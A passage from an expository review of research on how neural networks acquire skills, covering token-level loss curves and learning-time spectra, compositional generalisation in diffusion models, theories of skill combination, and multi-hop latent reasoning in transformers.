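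Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but didn't isolate the digits that require a carry from the previous column. In the best cluster, only 51 per cent of tokens involved a carry. In POLCA's best cluster, 97 per cent did, and that cluster held about three-quarters of the carries that POLCA had not discarded.

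They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and kept 26 directions. In 22 of these, at least one cluster had a simple grammatical description. One such cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Some clusters changed suddenly in one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

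This supports the idea that a smooth curve for one token can combine several abrupt changes. But the number of abrupt changes depends heavily on the chosen directions. In the addition task, 36 per cent of POLCA's clusters had a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss had levelled off. With random directions, only 3 per cent did, although carries still made up 90 per cent of one cluster. A breakthrough is also defined broadly, as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a curve that never changes sharply has such a point. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question, and so far they have tested POLCA only on small models.

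### The learning-time spectrum

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the token-level account at a much larger scale. They trained more than 110 models on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and analysed each axis of scale separately.

| Axis | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One model with 1.5 billion parameters, plus two further runs for comparison | 300 billion tokens |
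| Amount of data | 50 runs of a model with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

For the data and size axes, they tuned the training settings and used the lowest losses they could reach at each scale. They measured model size by computation per token rather than by parameter count, because some of the models use only part of their parameters on each token.

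They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss ℓ on each token as a function of the position a on the axis:

ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

ℓ_after is the final loss, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ is its midpoint, which they call the token's learning time. Δ can be negative, because the loss on some tokens rises as the model forgets something. The slope of each curve forms a pulse around τ, and the distribution of τ over all tokens is the learning-time spectrum.

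Wang and colleagues found that many tokens have early learning times and progressively fewer have late ones, approximately along a power law. They also sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time, shifted the average pulses to the same midpoint, and found that their shapes were very similar. This allowed them to rebuild the slope of the average loss curve from the spectrum and a single average pulse:

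−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

Here p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and g is the average pulse. The average loss falls quickly where many tokens have similar learning times. The reconstruction matched the measured slope closely on all three axes. In further tests with a model of only 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 per cent of the variation in the slope across three mixtures of training text and two ways of dividing text into tokens.

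The language model learns tokens in roughly the order that the independent-skills model predicts. It learns common tokens earlier than rare ones. It also learns harder tokens later, meaning those that need more preceding text to predict. On average, it learns tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, and tokens from code last.

An experiment with artificial data shows more directly that the timing of learning shapes the average loss curve. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, where longer expressions are harder. When every length was equally common, the network learned shorter expressions before longer ones, and the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. Changing the mix of difficulties therefore changed the shape of the average curve, as the token-level account predicts.

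### Using learning times to speed up training

Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They restarted training from step 2,000 and showed the model more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked ones. The loss on held-out text fell 11 per cent faster than with the original mixture.

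In the arithmetic task, they could examine why such a change helps. They shifted sampling probability from examples the network had already learned to examples it was about to learn. The network reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times faster, depending on when they made the change. Individual examples started improving earlier, but no more steeply than before.

The faster training shows that learning times are useful for prediction, but not that skills are discrete. A second version, which predicted each passage's future loss by fitting a smooth power law to its past loss, gave a similar speed-up of about 12 per cent. A passage contains many tokens, so its loss can be smooth whether or not the individual tokens improve in jumps. Researchers using either version have to measure the candidate passages beforehand, but they can reuse the measurements in later runs.

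### Whether an S-curve implies a discrete skill

An S-shaped curve with adjustable sharpness can fit both abrupt drops and gradual declines. The curve goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its drop over 4.4/λ units of the axis, where λ is the sharpness. On an axis 100 units long, a λ of 2 gives a drop that lasts about 2 units, while a λ of 0.05 gives one that lasts 88. The word "stepwise" in the study's title is therefore justified only if the typical transition is short compared with the whole run.

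Wang and colleagues report a median λ of 0.313, which gives a transition width of about 14 units, but they do not convert this into training steps or a share of the run. Their example curves show drops that take up only part of training. The median transition is about a third wider for English factual text than for code.

A skill can be partly learned even when the transition is short. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, the S-curve is steep in the middle, but the network has some of the skill throughout the rise.

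The similar pulse shapes raise a more specific problem for that version of the independent-skills model, in which a rarer skill takes longer to start improving and then improves proportionately more slowly. A token that depends on a skill learned ten times later should therefore improve ten times more slowly, but Wang and colleagues find that early and late tokens have pulses of about the same width. In the arithmetic task, too, the sharpness of the transition shows no strong trend with learning time. These results fit better with the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and takes equally long to learn each.

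A token is also not the same thing as a skill. Thousands of tokens can depend on one grammar rule, and one token can depend on several rules and facts. To explain the shape of the spectrum, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a token only once it has acquired every regularity the token requires. In the Canberra example, the model would not improve on the token until it knew the fact. On the polygenic account, each piece of knowledge improves the prediction somewhat. Fitting a single S-curve does not distinguish these accounts very well, because it finds the largest drop in loss and assigns the token one learning time even if there are several smaller drops.

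*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* examines OLMo-2 language models trained on different amounts of data and finds that the losses on individual tokens follow very different and often noisy paths, with no obvious common formula. This conflicts with the claim that most tokens follow the same S-shape. The success of the reconstruction doesn't resolve the conflict, because the average of the fitted curves will match the average loss whenever the individual fits are reasonably good, whatever family of curves the researchers choose. Using one pulse for all tokens is a stricter test, because it should fail if late tokens improved much more gradually than early ones. But it tests averages over large groups, and single tokens within those groups can still behave quite differently.

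The polygenic account can fit any falling curve because it sets no limit on the number of quanta per token. It is testable only when it predicts something about several tokens together. For example, all tokens that depend on the same skill should improve at the same time, and they should do so again in a new run.

Some evidence suggests that the timing of loss drops is repeatable. Wang and colleagues show tokens whose losses drop at nearly the same point in three runs with different seeds. They cite similar results from *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024). Repeatable timing makes it less likely that the drops are noise, although a gradual process could be just as repeatable. A decisive test would be to name the skill first, then predict which tokens will improve and when.

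### Power laws from data without unequal skills

The independent-skills model does make one useful prediction about average loss when both model size and data are limited. The usual formula adds a term for model size to a separate term for data, so extra data should help small and large models equally. In the independent-skills model, extra data helps little if the network has no room for more skills. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared a formula based on this idea with the usual one:

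L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

U is the number of different tokens in the training data, which the models could read many times. Across 20 combinations of five model sizes and four datasets, extra data helped large models more. The new formula had a typical error of 0.013, compared with 0.027 for the usual one, even though it has one fewer adjustable constant. Adding a constant for how sharply the limit shifts from model size to data reduced the error to 0.008. This supports the idea that size and data limit learning jointly, but a model without discrete skills could have the same property.

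Barkeshli and colleagues cast doubt on a more basic inference, that a power law in the loss implies a power law in the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 points, each linked to 13 others on average, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a random neighbour. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The sequences visited all points about equally often, and the links from each point were equally likely to be followed, so neither the frequencies of the points nor the transitions between them followed a power law.

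If the moves from each point counted as a separate skill, all the skills would be about equally common. The independent-skills model would then predict that a network learns almost all of them at about the same dataset size, making the loss fall steeply there. Instead, the removable loss followed approximate power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted the losses much better than exponential curves did.

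Loss can follow a power law even when there is no set of common and rare skills to learn. Suppose a program estimates the probability of each move by counting how often it occurs in D training tokens. As D grows, its estimates gradually become more accurate, and the removable loss falls approximately as 1/D. The transformers' loss fell with a different exponent, so they were not simply counting.

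The result doesn't show that language models learn in this way. The exponents for random graphs are much larger than those for language, and they depend on careful tuning and on the range of scales used for the fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained similar transformers on sequences that preserved only the frequencies of word pairs, the parameter exponent was 0.98, compared with about 0.50 on real text. The structure of language therefore affects how fast the loss falls, even if a power law can arise without it. Later work tries to predict the exponents from the statistics of text.

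The training setup may also produce power laws. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace one to the standard loss and to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When one answer is much more likely than the others, the gradients shrink as the prediction improves, and the loss falls as the number of training steps to the power −1/3. On this account, even a single prediction can improve along a power law instead of in a jump. The average loss fits both this explanation and a sum of many small drops. Researchers need the loss curves of single tokens to tell them apart, and the current evidence on the shapes of those curves conflicts.

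## Skills that multiply: image generators learning to combine shape, colour and size

The loss on a single token rarely shows which skills a network used to predict it. Skills are easier to assess in a generated image, where shape, colour and size can each be checked separately. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used such images to study composite tasks, which a network can solve only by combining simpler abilities. They propose that success on a composite task is the product of success at each ability it needs, so one weak ability keeps the whole score low.

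### The concept graph

Okawa and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a common type of image generator. During training, the network receives pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In this experiment, a label supplied with the noise specified what to draw, using one binary digit each for shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small).

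These attributes allow eight combinations, which form the corners of a cube. Okawa and colleagues call this cube a concept graph. Each edge joins two combinations that differ in one attribute. The concept distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ, so a large red circle and a small blue circle are at distance 2.

The training set contained 5,000 pictures of four combinations: the large red circle, the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. The last three each differ from the large red circle in one attribute, so this is the smallest set that shows each attribute changing on its own. Three of the four held-out combinations are one attribute away from the nearest training combination (distance 1), and the fourth, the small blue triangle, is two away (distance 2).

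To score the results, the researchers trained three linear probes, simple classifiers that recognise shape, colour and size. All three were 100 per cent accurate on test pictures from the original dataset. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the diffusion model generated 50 pictures of every combination. A picture counted as correct only if all three attributes were right.

### The order in which unseen combinations appear

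The network learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the 4th epoch, but most objects were red until about the 10th. Blue appeared around the 20th epoch for the combinations at distance 1, and around the 40th for the small blue triangle. By then the network was already getting the triangle's shape and size right, so the delay was in learning its colour.

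The order was the same when Okawa and colleagues added background colour as a fourth attribute, which put one combination at distance 3. It held only partly for photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, where the network learned one unseen combination before the training combinations. The researchers attribute this to a gender imbalance in the data.

They also point out that red was the majority colour in the training set. But if the four training combinations were equally common, large objects and circles had the same three-to-one majority, so frequency alone doesn't explain why the model learned colour more slowly than size or shape.

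Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, identify another factor, which they call concept signal. It measures how much the picture changes when an attribute changes. They varied how much red differed from blue and how much large differed from small. The larger the difference, the sooner the network learned to use that attribute in an unseen combination. When size had the stronger signal, the network at first produced small red circles when asked for small blue ones.

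Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derive a similar result from a simplified task in which a network learns to reproduce its input. In a one-layer linear network that starts at zero, the error on each attribute shrinks as e^(−at), where

a = σ² + μ²/s

Here μ is the strength of the signal, σ is the spread of the data in that direction, and s is the number of attributes. When the spread is small, doubling the signal makes learning about four times as fast. In deeper networks, the output can move towards the unseen combination, turn back towards a training example with a strong signal, then approach the unseen combination again. Yang and colleagues also found that a diffusion model's accuracy on unseen combinations didn't rise steadily, so the parts of a composite task don't always improve together.

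The order in which abilities appear can also depend on whether training time or the amount of data increases. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300. About ten large blue circles were enough for the network to start learning to change colour. It learned to change shape only above a threshold number of large red triangles. Colour was the slowest ability to appear over training time, but it appeared quickly as the amount of data grew.

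### The multiplicative hypothesis

If errors in the three attributes are independent, the chance of a correct picture is

P = a_shape × a_size × a_colour

where each a is the probability of getting that attribute right. With abilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, P is 0.08. Raising the third ability to 0.9 raises P to 0.73. The average of the three abilities rises only from 0.63 to 0.90, which looks much more gradual. The same arithmetic underlies the objection that exact-match scoring creates jumps.

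However, multiplication doesn't explain why the colour ability improved quickly. While shape and size stay at 0.9, P is 0.81 times the colour ability, so it rises just as abruptly as colour does. Multiplication makes the curve steeper only when several abilities improve together. If all three go from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, P goes from 0.03 to 0.22 to 0.73.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for a task that needs n separate abilities. Suppose the network has a probability p of learning each missing ability at every step and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all n after t steps is

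P(t) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table shows how many steps this takes when p is 0.05.

| Abilities needed | Steps to reach 10% | Steps to reach 50% | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 2 | 7 | 24 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| 8 | 27 | 49 | 85 |

Each doubling of n delays the halfway point by only 10 to 13 steps. The researchers conclude that a network which keeps learning basic abilities will gain a rapidly growing number of combinations. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes 43 steps for one ability and 58 for eight, but it looks more sudden for eight because the flat stretch before it is much longer. The researchers describe the curves as sharper for larger n, though that depends on the horizontal axis.

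### Does the product only look sudden?

If P is the product of several smoothly improving abilities, it looks smooth on a logarithmic axis, because log P is the sum of their logs. If three equal abilities double from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, P increases eightfold each time, from 0.001 to 0.008, 0.064 and 0.512. On a logarithmic axis all three steps are the same height, but on an ordinary axis the first two are tiny compared with the third. On this account, P appears to jump on an ordinary axis without any sudden change inside the network.

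Alternatively, the network may be unable to start learning the composite task until it has learned the parts, as in the three-task parity experiment by Liu and colleagues. In their equations for such cases, the strength of the parts multiplies the speed at which the network learns the composite task, not its score on that task. The score can then stay at chance while the parts improve, and a logarithmic axis doesn't remove the delay.

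To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to score each part separately, multiply those scores, and compare the product with the score on the combination at the same checkpoints. If the combination's improvement only looks sudden, its score should match the product throughout training, even while both are small. If the parts are prerequisites, the combination's score should stay below the product at first and catch up later. Researchers can test for a prerequisite more directly by removing the training examples for one part and checking whether the model learns the combination later.

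The test must also be large enough to detect rare successes, and 50 pictures are too few to reveal a success rate of 1 per cent reliably. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answers the logarithmic argument by saying that curves keep their shape when both axes are logarithmic. He recommends plotting the error rate instead of accuracy, because accuracy is often zero, which has no logarithm. But plotting the error rate doesn't test whether the score is a product. When accuracy rises from 0.001 to 0.064, the error rate falls only from 0.999 to 0.936, which looks flat on either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

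The picture experiment can't settle the question either, because Okawa and colleagues measured the three attributes and their combination on the same pictures. A picture is correct when all three attributes are correct, so the combined score will be close to the product of the three attribute scores unless the errors are strongly related. Even then, if each attribute scores 0.9, the combined score must be between 0.7 and 0.9.

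Although the training set included blue circles, the network learned to make small triangles blue much later than it did for objects at distance 1. It therefore had no single colour ability that applied equally to every shape and size, and a product of three fixed abilities would not predict the delay.

The failure was clearer with another training set, which included both values of every attribute but had only triangles as small objects. The network generated small triangles when given the label for small circles. Further training with one extra combination didn't reliably fix this, and in some cases the network lost combinations it had already learned.

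### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Park and colleagues tested whether a network can have an ability before ordinary prompts reveal it. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary labels, some of the five runs reached almost 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed.

They then tried two other ways of getting small blue circles from the same checkpoints:

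- **Changing the internal representation:** they strengthened the "blue" component of the vector that the network computes from the label, and weakened the "large" component.
- **Exaggerating the label:** they asked for a stronger blue than any in the training set. For example, they changed the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95).

Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but not much earlier. Park and colleagues conclude that the network suddenly learns to separate colour from size at that point, and later learns to connect ordinary labels to this ability. To check this, they replaced the label-processing part of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of a successful run. Ordinary labels then began to work at about the same step as the two methods.

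The start of a sudden gain therefore depends partly on how researchers test for the ability. The interventions have an advantage over ordinary prompts because the researchers tried several strengths and, for exaggerated labels, reported the best result. But extra attempts alone can't explain why both methods failed before roughly the same step in every run.

In CelebA, the network did not learn to generate women wearing hats from ordinary labels within 2 million steps. But changing its internal representation produced such pictures after about 500,000 steps. Park and colleagues caution that their main results come from simple artificial data, and that real concepts are often hierarchical or describe relations between things.

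### Arora and Goyal's theory of skill combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) works out what a falling loss implies about combinations of skills, without modelling how training works. It uses a graph that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it. For example, if a sentence says that councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, working out who "they" are takes grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations.

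A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts linked to that skill. Its competence on a k'-tuple, a group of k' skills, is its success rate on texts linked to all of them. The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. Each text needs k skills, which nature picks at random.
2. The loss on the multiple-choice questions closely tracks the avoidable part of the ordinary next-word loss.
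3. The avoidable loss falls with scale as a power law. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data roughly halve it.

The loss limits the share θ of texts on which the model makes serious mistakes, but doesn't show which texts these are. The mistakes could all involve the same few skills. Arora and Goyal prove that random links limit this concentration. At least a share 1 − α of skills have no more than a share βθ of their texts among the failures, provided that

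H(θ) < kθ·[βα·ln β + (1 − βα)·ln((1 − βα)/(1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ·ln θ − (1 − θ)·ln(1 − θ). The left side reflects the number of ways to choose the failed texts. The right side reflects how unlikely it is that random links from those texts would concentrate on a share α of the skills.

Suppose each text needs 8 skills and the model fails on 10 per cent of texts. The theorem then guarantees a failure rate of at most about 31 per cent for at least 80 per cent of skills. If each text needs 16 skills, that limit falls to about 24 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that, for the same loss, a model learns more from complex text.

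To extend the result to k'-tuples, Arora and Goyal join k' texts into a bundle, which counts as a failure if the model fails on any of them. The failure rate is then at most k'θ. The bundle needs k × k' skills, which they regard as k random k'-tuples, so the same theorem applies. Cutting the loss by a factor of k' therefore gives k'-tuples the same guarantee that single skills had before. Under the third assumption, this reduction requires scaling up tenfold for pairs, a hundredfold for groups of four, and a thousandfold for groups of eight.

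With 10,000 skills, there are about 10^32 ways to choose eight in order. A training set of 10^13 tokens can't contain most of them, so a model that handles most groups of eight must be combining skills in ways that weren't in its training data.

This result agrees with the multiplicative hypothesis when errors are small. If a single skill works 90 per cent of the time, halving its error rate raises that to 95 per cent, and two such skills together then work about 90 per cent of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). But the theory doesn't predict a jump. Arora and Goyal call the process "slow emergence", in which combinations improve gradually, not far behind the skills they need.

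The theory's largest leap is from ordinary text to skill combinations. It counts success on a text as success on every group of skills that the text needs. It also assumes, based on the scaling law, that the loss will keep falling on new text, where many of the combinations are new. It doesn't explain how a network learns to combine skills. Skills in real text also don't mix at random. Legal vocabulary usually appears alongside legal reasoning, so a model could do well on familiar groups of skills and fail on unusual ones. The second assumption is also unproven. Arora and Goyal show only that there are questions with the required link to the loss, and these questions are somewhat artificial.

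In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and Gupta (2023) tested unusual combinations of skills by picking k skills at random and asking chatbots to write a text that used all of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which suggests, by their probability calculations, that it combined skills in ways it had not seen in training. The result supports the theory's conclusion, but doesn't show how the ability grows with scale.

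Models can also fail to combine skills they have learned separately. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests language models on pairs of skills in which the second must be applied to the result of the first. One possible reason for failure was that the name of the second skill came between the first skill and its input. Retraining each skill with distracting text in that position still left median accuracy on the combinations at only 0.3 per cent. If the success rate on a pair were the product of the two skills' separate success rates, two skills that each worked half the time would give 25 per cent.

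### Learning D^T tasks from a few examples

Training on some combinations may be enough to unlock the rest. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, study tasks with T steps, where each step uses one of D possible operations. There are D^T such tasks. They prove that a suitable learning method can handle all of them after training on about

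D·ln(100·D·T)

randomly chosen tasks. With 10 operations and 5 steps, that is 86 tasks out of 100,000.

The learner has to see every operation at every step, but not every combination of operations. A random task leaves out a given operation at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D. The chance that m tasks all leave it out at that step is (1 − 1/D)^m, which is at most 1/(100·D·T) for the number of tasks above. There are D·T operations to cover, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 1 per cent.

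The share of all tasks whose operations have each appeared at the right step is, on average,

(1 − (1 − 1/D)^m)^T

Okawa and colleagues use the same formula for learning over time, with training steps in place of training tasks. For 10 operations and 5 steps, the share is about 1 per cent after 5 training tasks, 12 per cent after 10, 52 per cent after 20 and 93 per cent after 40. A small increase in the variety of training tasks can therefore make a very large number of new tasks learnable.

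The proof assumes that the learner sees the result of each step and has unlimited examples of each training task, and that these examples contain enough information to tell the operations apart. At test time, the learner also needs some solved examples of the new task. The proof shows that a suitable learning method exists, but it doesn't show that a transformer will find it.

Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore trained transformers on sparse parity. Each prompt contained solved examples, from which the model had to work out which bits mattered. When it had to give the answer directly, it did only slightly better than guessing on new tasks, however many tasks it had trained on. When the examples also showed the running parity after each relevant bit, it solved new tasks almost perfectly. With 15 bits, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, whether three or seven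 of the bits mattered. There are about 6,400 possible tasks when seven matter.

In a chain of translations between languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, which is faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate along the chain.

The choice of training tasks also matters. In a parity task with ten bits and three relevant positions, the researchers removed from training every task that used both bit 4 and bit 6. The model still reached 96.2 per cent accuracy on those tasks, because each bit had appeared in other combinations. When they instead removed every task with bit 5 in second place, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6 per cent, no better than guessing. Bit 5 had appeared in other places during training, but the model didn't transfer what it had learned to second place.

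## Multi-hop questions: how the number of reasoning steps affects when a model succeeds

Abedsoltan and colleagues' transformers learned new parity tasks easily from examples that showed every step, but hardly at all from examples that showed only the answer. Questions about linked facts pose the same problem. Researchers can set exactly how many dependent steps such a question has, a number called its compositional depth. A k-hop question requires k facts, and each lookup after the first needs the result of the one before. "In which country was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" has two hops. The first hop is from the book to its author, Mary Shelley, and the second is from Shelley to her country of birth, England. Asking for the capital of that country adds a third. Researchers call the intermediate answers, such as Mary Shelley, bridge entities.

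A language model that writes out its reasoning can work through one hop at a time. Without written reasoning, it must complete every hop in one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. Researchers call this implicit or latent reasoning.

### The data needed for each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on facts about invented people. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people in five tiers of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", link each person to people in the tier above. The training text contains every fact and the answers to some possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test uses the remaining questions. Every question starts from a person in the lowest tier, and each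 hop can follow any of the 20 relations, so there are 40,000 questions with two hops, 800,000 with three and 16 million with four.

| Training questions | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | – | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

Each extra hop therefore multiplied the data needed by about ten. In the smaller dataset, with 250 people and ten relations, 4,000 questions were enough for two hops, 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but the rate is uncertain because they tested only three depths and a few dataset sizes, and two-hop questions may need less data than the smallest amount they tried. Larger networks, with up to 774 million parameters, needed about as much data as the original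 on the smaller dataset.

Questions with more hops need more training data mostly because they allow more combinations of relations, rather than because each chain contains more facts. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. That restriction leaves 400 possible sequences of relations, the same number as for two-hop questions.

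On four-hop questions, accuracy rose from 6.3 to 100 per cent when the training data doubled. Every answer is a single token, so the jump doesn't come from requiring several tokens to be right at once. Accuracy also rose abruptly during training. With 400,000 three-hop questions, it reached 100 per cent by step 5,000 of 20,000. With 200,000 questions, it was only about 10 per cent at that step and rose later. With much less data, it stayed close to chance for the whole run. In the successful four-hop network, the parts that handle the first three hops all appeared at around step 17,000, rather than one after another.

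With a curriculum, which introduces two-hop questions first and harder ones later, the network learned four-hop questions from 100,000 examples instead of 2 million. Even counting the 132,000 easier questions, it needed almost nine times less data. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start didn't reduce the number of four-hop examples needed on the larger dataset, so the order of training mattered. With the curriculum, the network built the parts for later hops on top of those it already had.

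### Why each hop needs more layers

Yao and colleagues studied how the four-hop network works by replacing its internal state at one layer with the state from a question with a different bridge entity. Changing the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly at layer 1, changing the second mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones at deeper layers. The network therefore looks up one person after another as the calculation moves through its layers.

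Networks with too few layers do poorly, as this mechanism predicts. On the smaller dataset, a three-layer network scored 96 per cent on two hops, 55 per cent on three and 38 per cent on four. A five-layer network scored 100, 100 and 95 per cent.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the model needs a minimum number of layers to answer these questions. The question lists the relations before the starting person's name, and a GPT-style transformer can't look ahead, so its computations at the relation words can't depend on the name. The last four tokens, starting with the name, can get information about the relations only through attention. If the network has L layers with H attention heads each, and each head passes on d numbers of p bits, those four tokens can receive at most 4LHdp bits.

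Those bits must distinguish all the sequences of relations that lead to different results. The researchers construct two relations that produce at least 1.5^k distinct results when applied k times in various orders. Telling these apart takes at least k·log₂(1.5) bits, which is more than k/2, so

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that where each head attends doesn't depend on the starting person, and nobody has shown whether the result holds without this assumption. The bound is also very loose. With 12 heads, 768 numbers and 16 bits, it requires a second layer only above about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that a few hops need several layers therefore comes only from the experiments.

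### Which facts a network can combine

In Yao and colleagues' two-hop dataset, the training questions used each second-hop fact about ten times on average. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training questions don't use a fact at all. They trained an eight-layer transformer on practised facts, which appeared both on their own and in two-hop training questions, and isolated facts, which appeared only on their own.

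The network first memorised the training data, then learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, and much later learned to use an isolated fact as the first hop. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop.

| First fact | Second fact | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Succeed after a delay |
| Isolated | Practised | Succeed later still |
| Practised | Isolated | Fail |
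| Isolated | Isolated | Fail |

When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of all training questions, the network failed on new questions that needed those facts there, even if it had used them as first hops. It could learn new combinations from two-hop questions alone, though it learned sooner when the training data also stated the facts separately.

The stages correspond to changes inside the network. Even during memorisation, Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the middle layers in 92 per cent of cases when it came from a practised fact, so the network had the information before it could use it. Later, the internal states for the same bridge entity became similar, whichever fact had led to it. They could then move such a state into another question, and the network would continue from the new bridge entity.

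*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) found the same pattern and explained why the second hop fails. When the network recalls a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into an output word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact, which they have never learned to do for isolated facts. Extra training that gave the upper layers these facts as internal states, without any two-hop questions, greatly improved performance on the failing cases.

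Karmim, Martí and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of symbols in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026). They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models scored about 97 per cent on single facts, such as a birthday, but about 1 per cent on questions like "When was X's friend born?", where the multiplicative formula would predict about 94 per cent. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all failed.

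The researchers then added training text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine different formats. The best format raised two-hop accuracy to 76 per cent for people who appeared in that text but whose questions were left out of the final question-answering training. For people who never appeared in it, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2 per cent with every format. Text that named the friend explicitly didn't help on its own.

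Even the 76 per cent may overstate what the models learned, because they had already read combined facts about those people and may have recalled some of the correct answers. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1 to 2 per cent for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

Together, these experiments show that an ordinary transformer can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them in one pass, unless it has also been trained to use the second fact as a second hop. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a result for larger models that fits this explanation. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B failed to combine two invented facts learned through extra training, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The real facts had probably appeared in many more contexts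 in the models' training data, perhaps including as second hops.

### Reusing the same layers

If the upper layers fail because they lack facts stored in the lower ones, a network that runs its input through the same layers repeatedly should avoid the problem. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with a block of four layers. With only one run through the block, the network never learned to combine two isolated facts. With two runs it learned after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four runs after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two runs, also failed. The gain with repeated runs came late, after accuracy on new combinations of practised facts was almost perfect.

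Reusing layers also let networks learn to answer questions with more hops. Kohli and colleagues used a curriculum that added one hop whenever the network reached 95 per cent accuracy. One network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn questions with up to four hops, but fewer than 8,000 steps for each additional hop, up to 22 hops. It had apparently learned a general procedure that it could extend.

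The network could sometimes answer questions with more hops than it had seen in training if the researchers ran the block more times during testing. After training with eight runs on questions of up to 12 hops, it could answer questions of up to 19 hops. Too many runs made the answers worse, which limited how many hops it could handle.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the network answered questions without using most of the chain. This version had seemed to work far better, because networks trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80-hop questions. But when Kohli and colleagues replaced parts of the internal state on a 60-hop question, only the last few relations had much effect on the answer.

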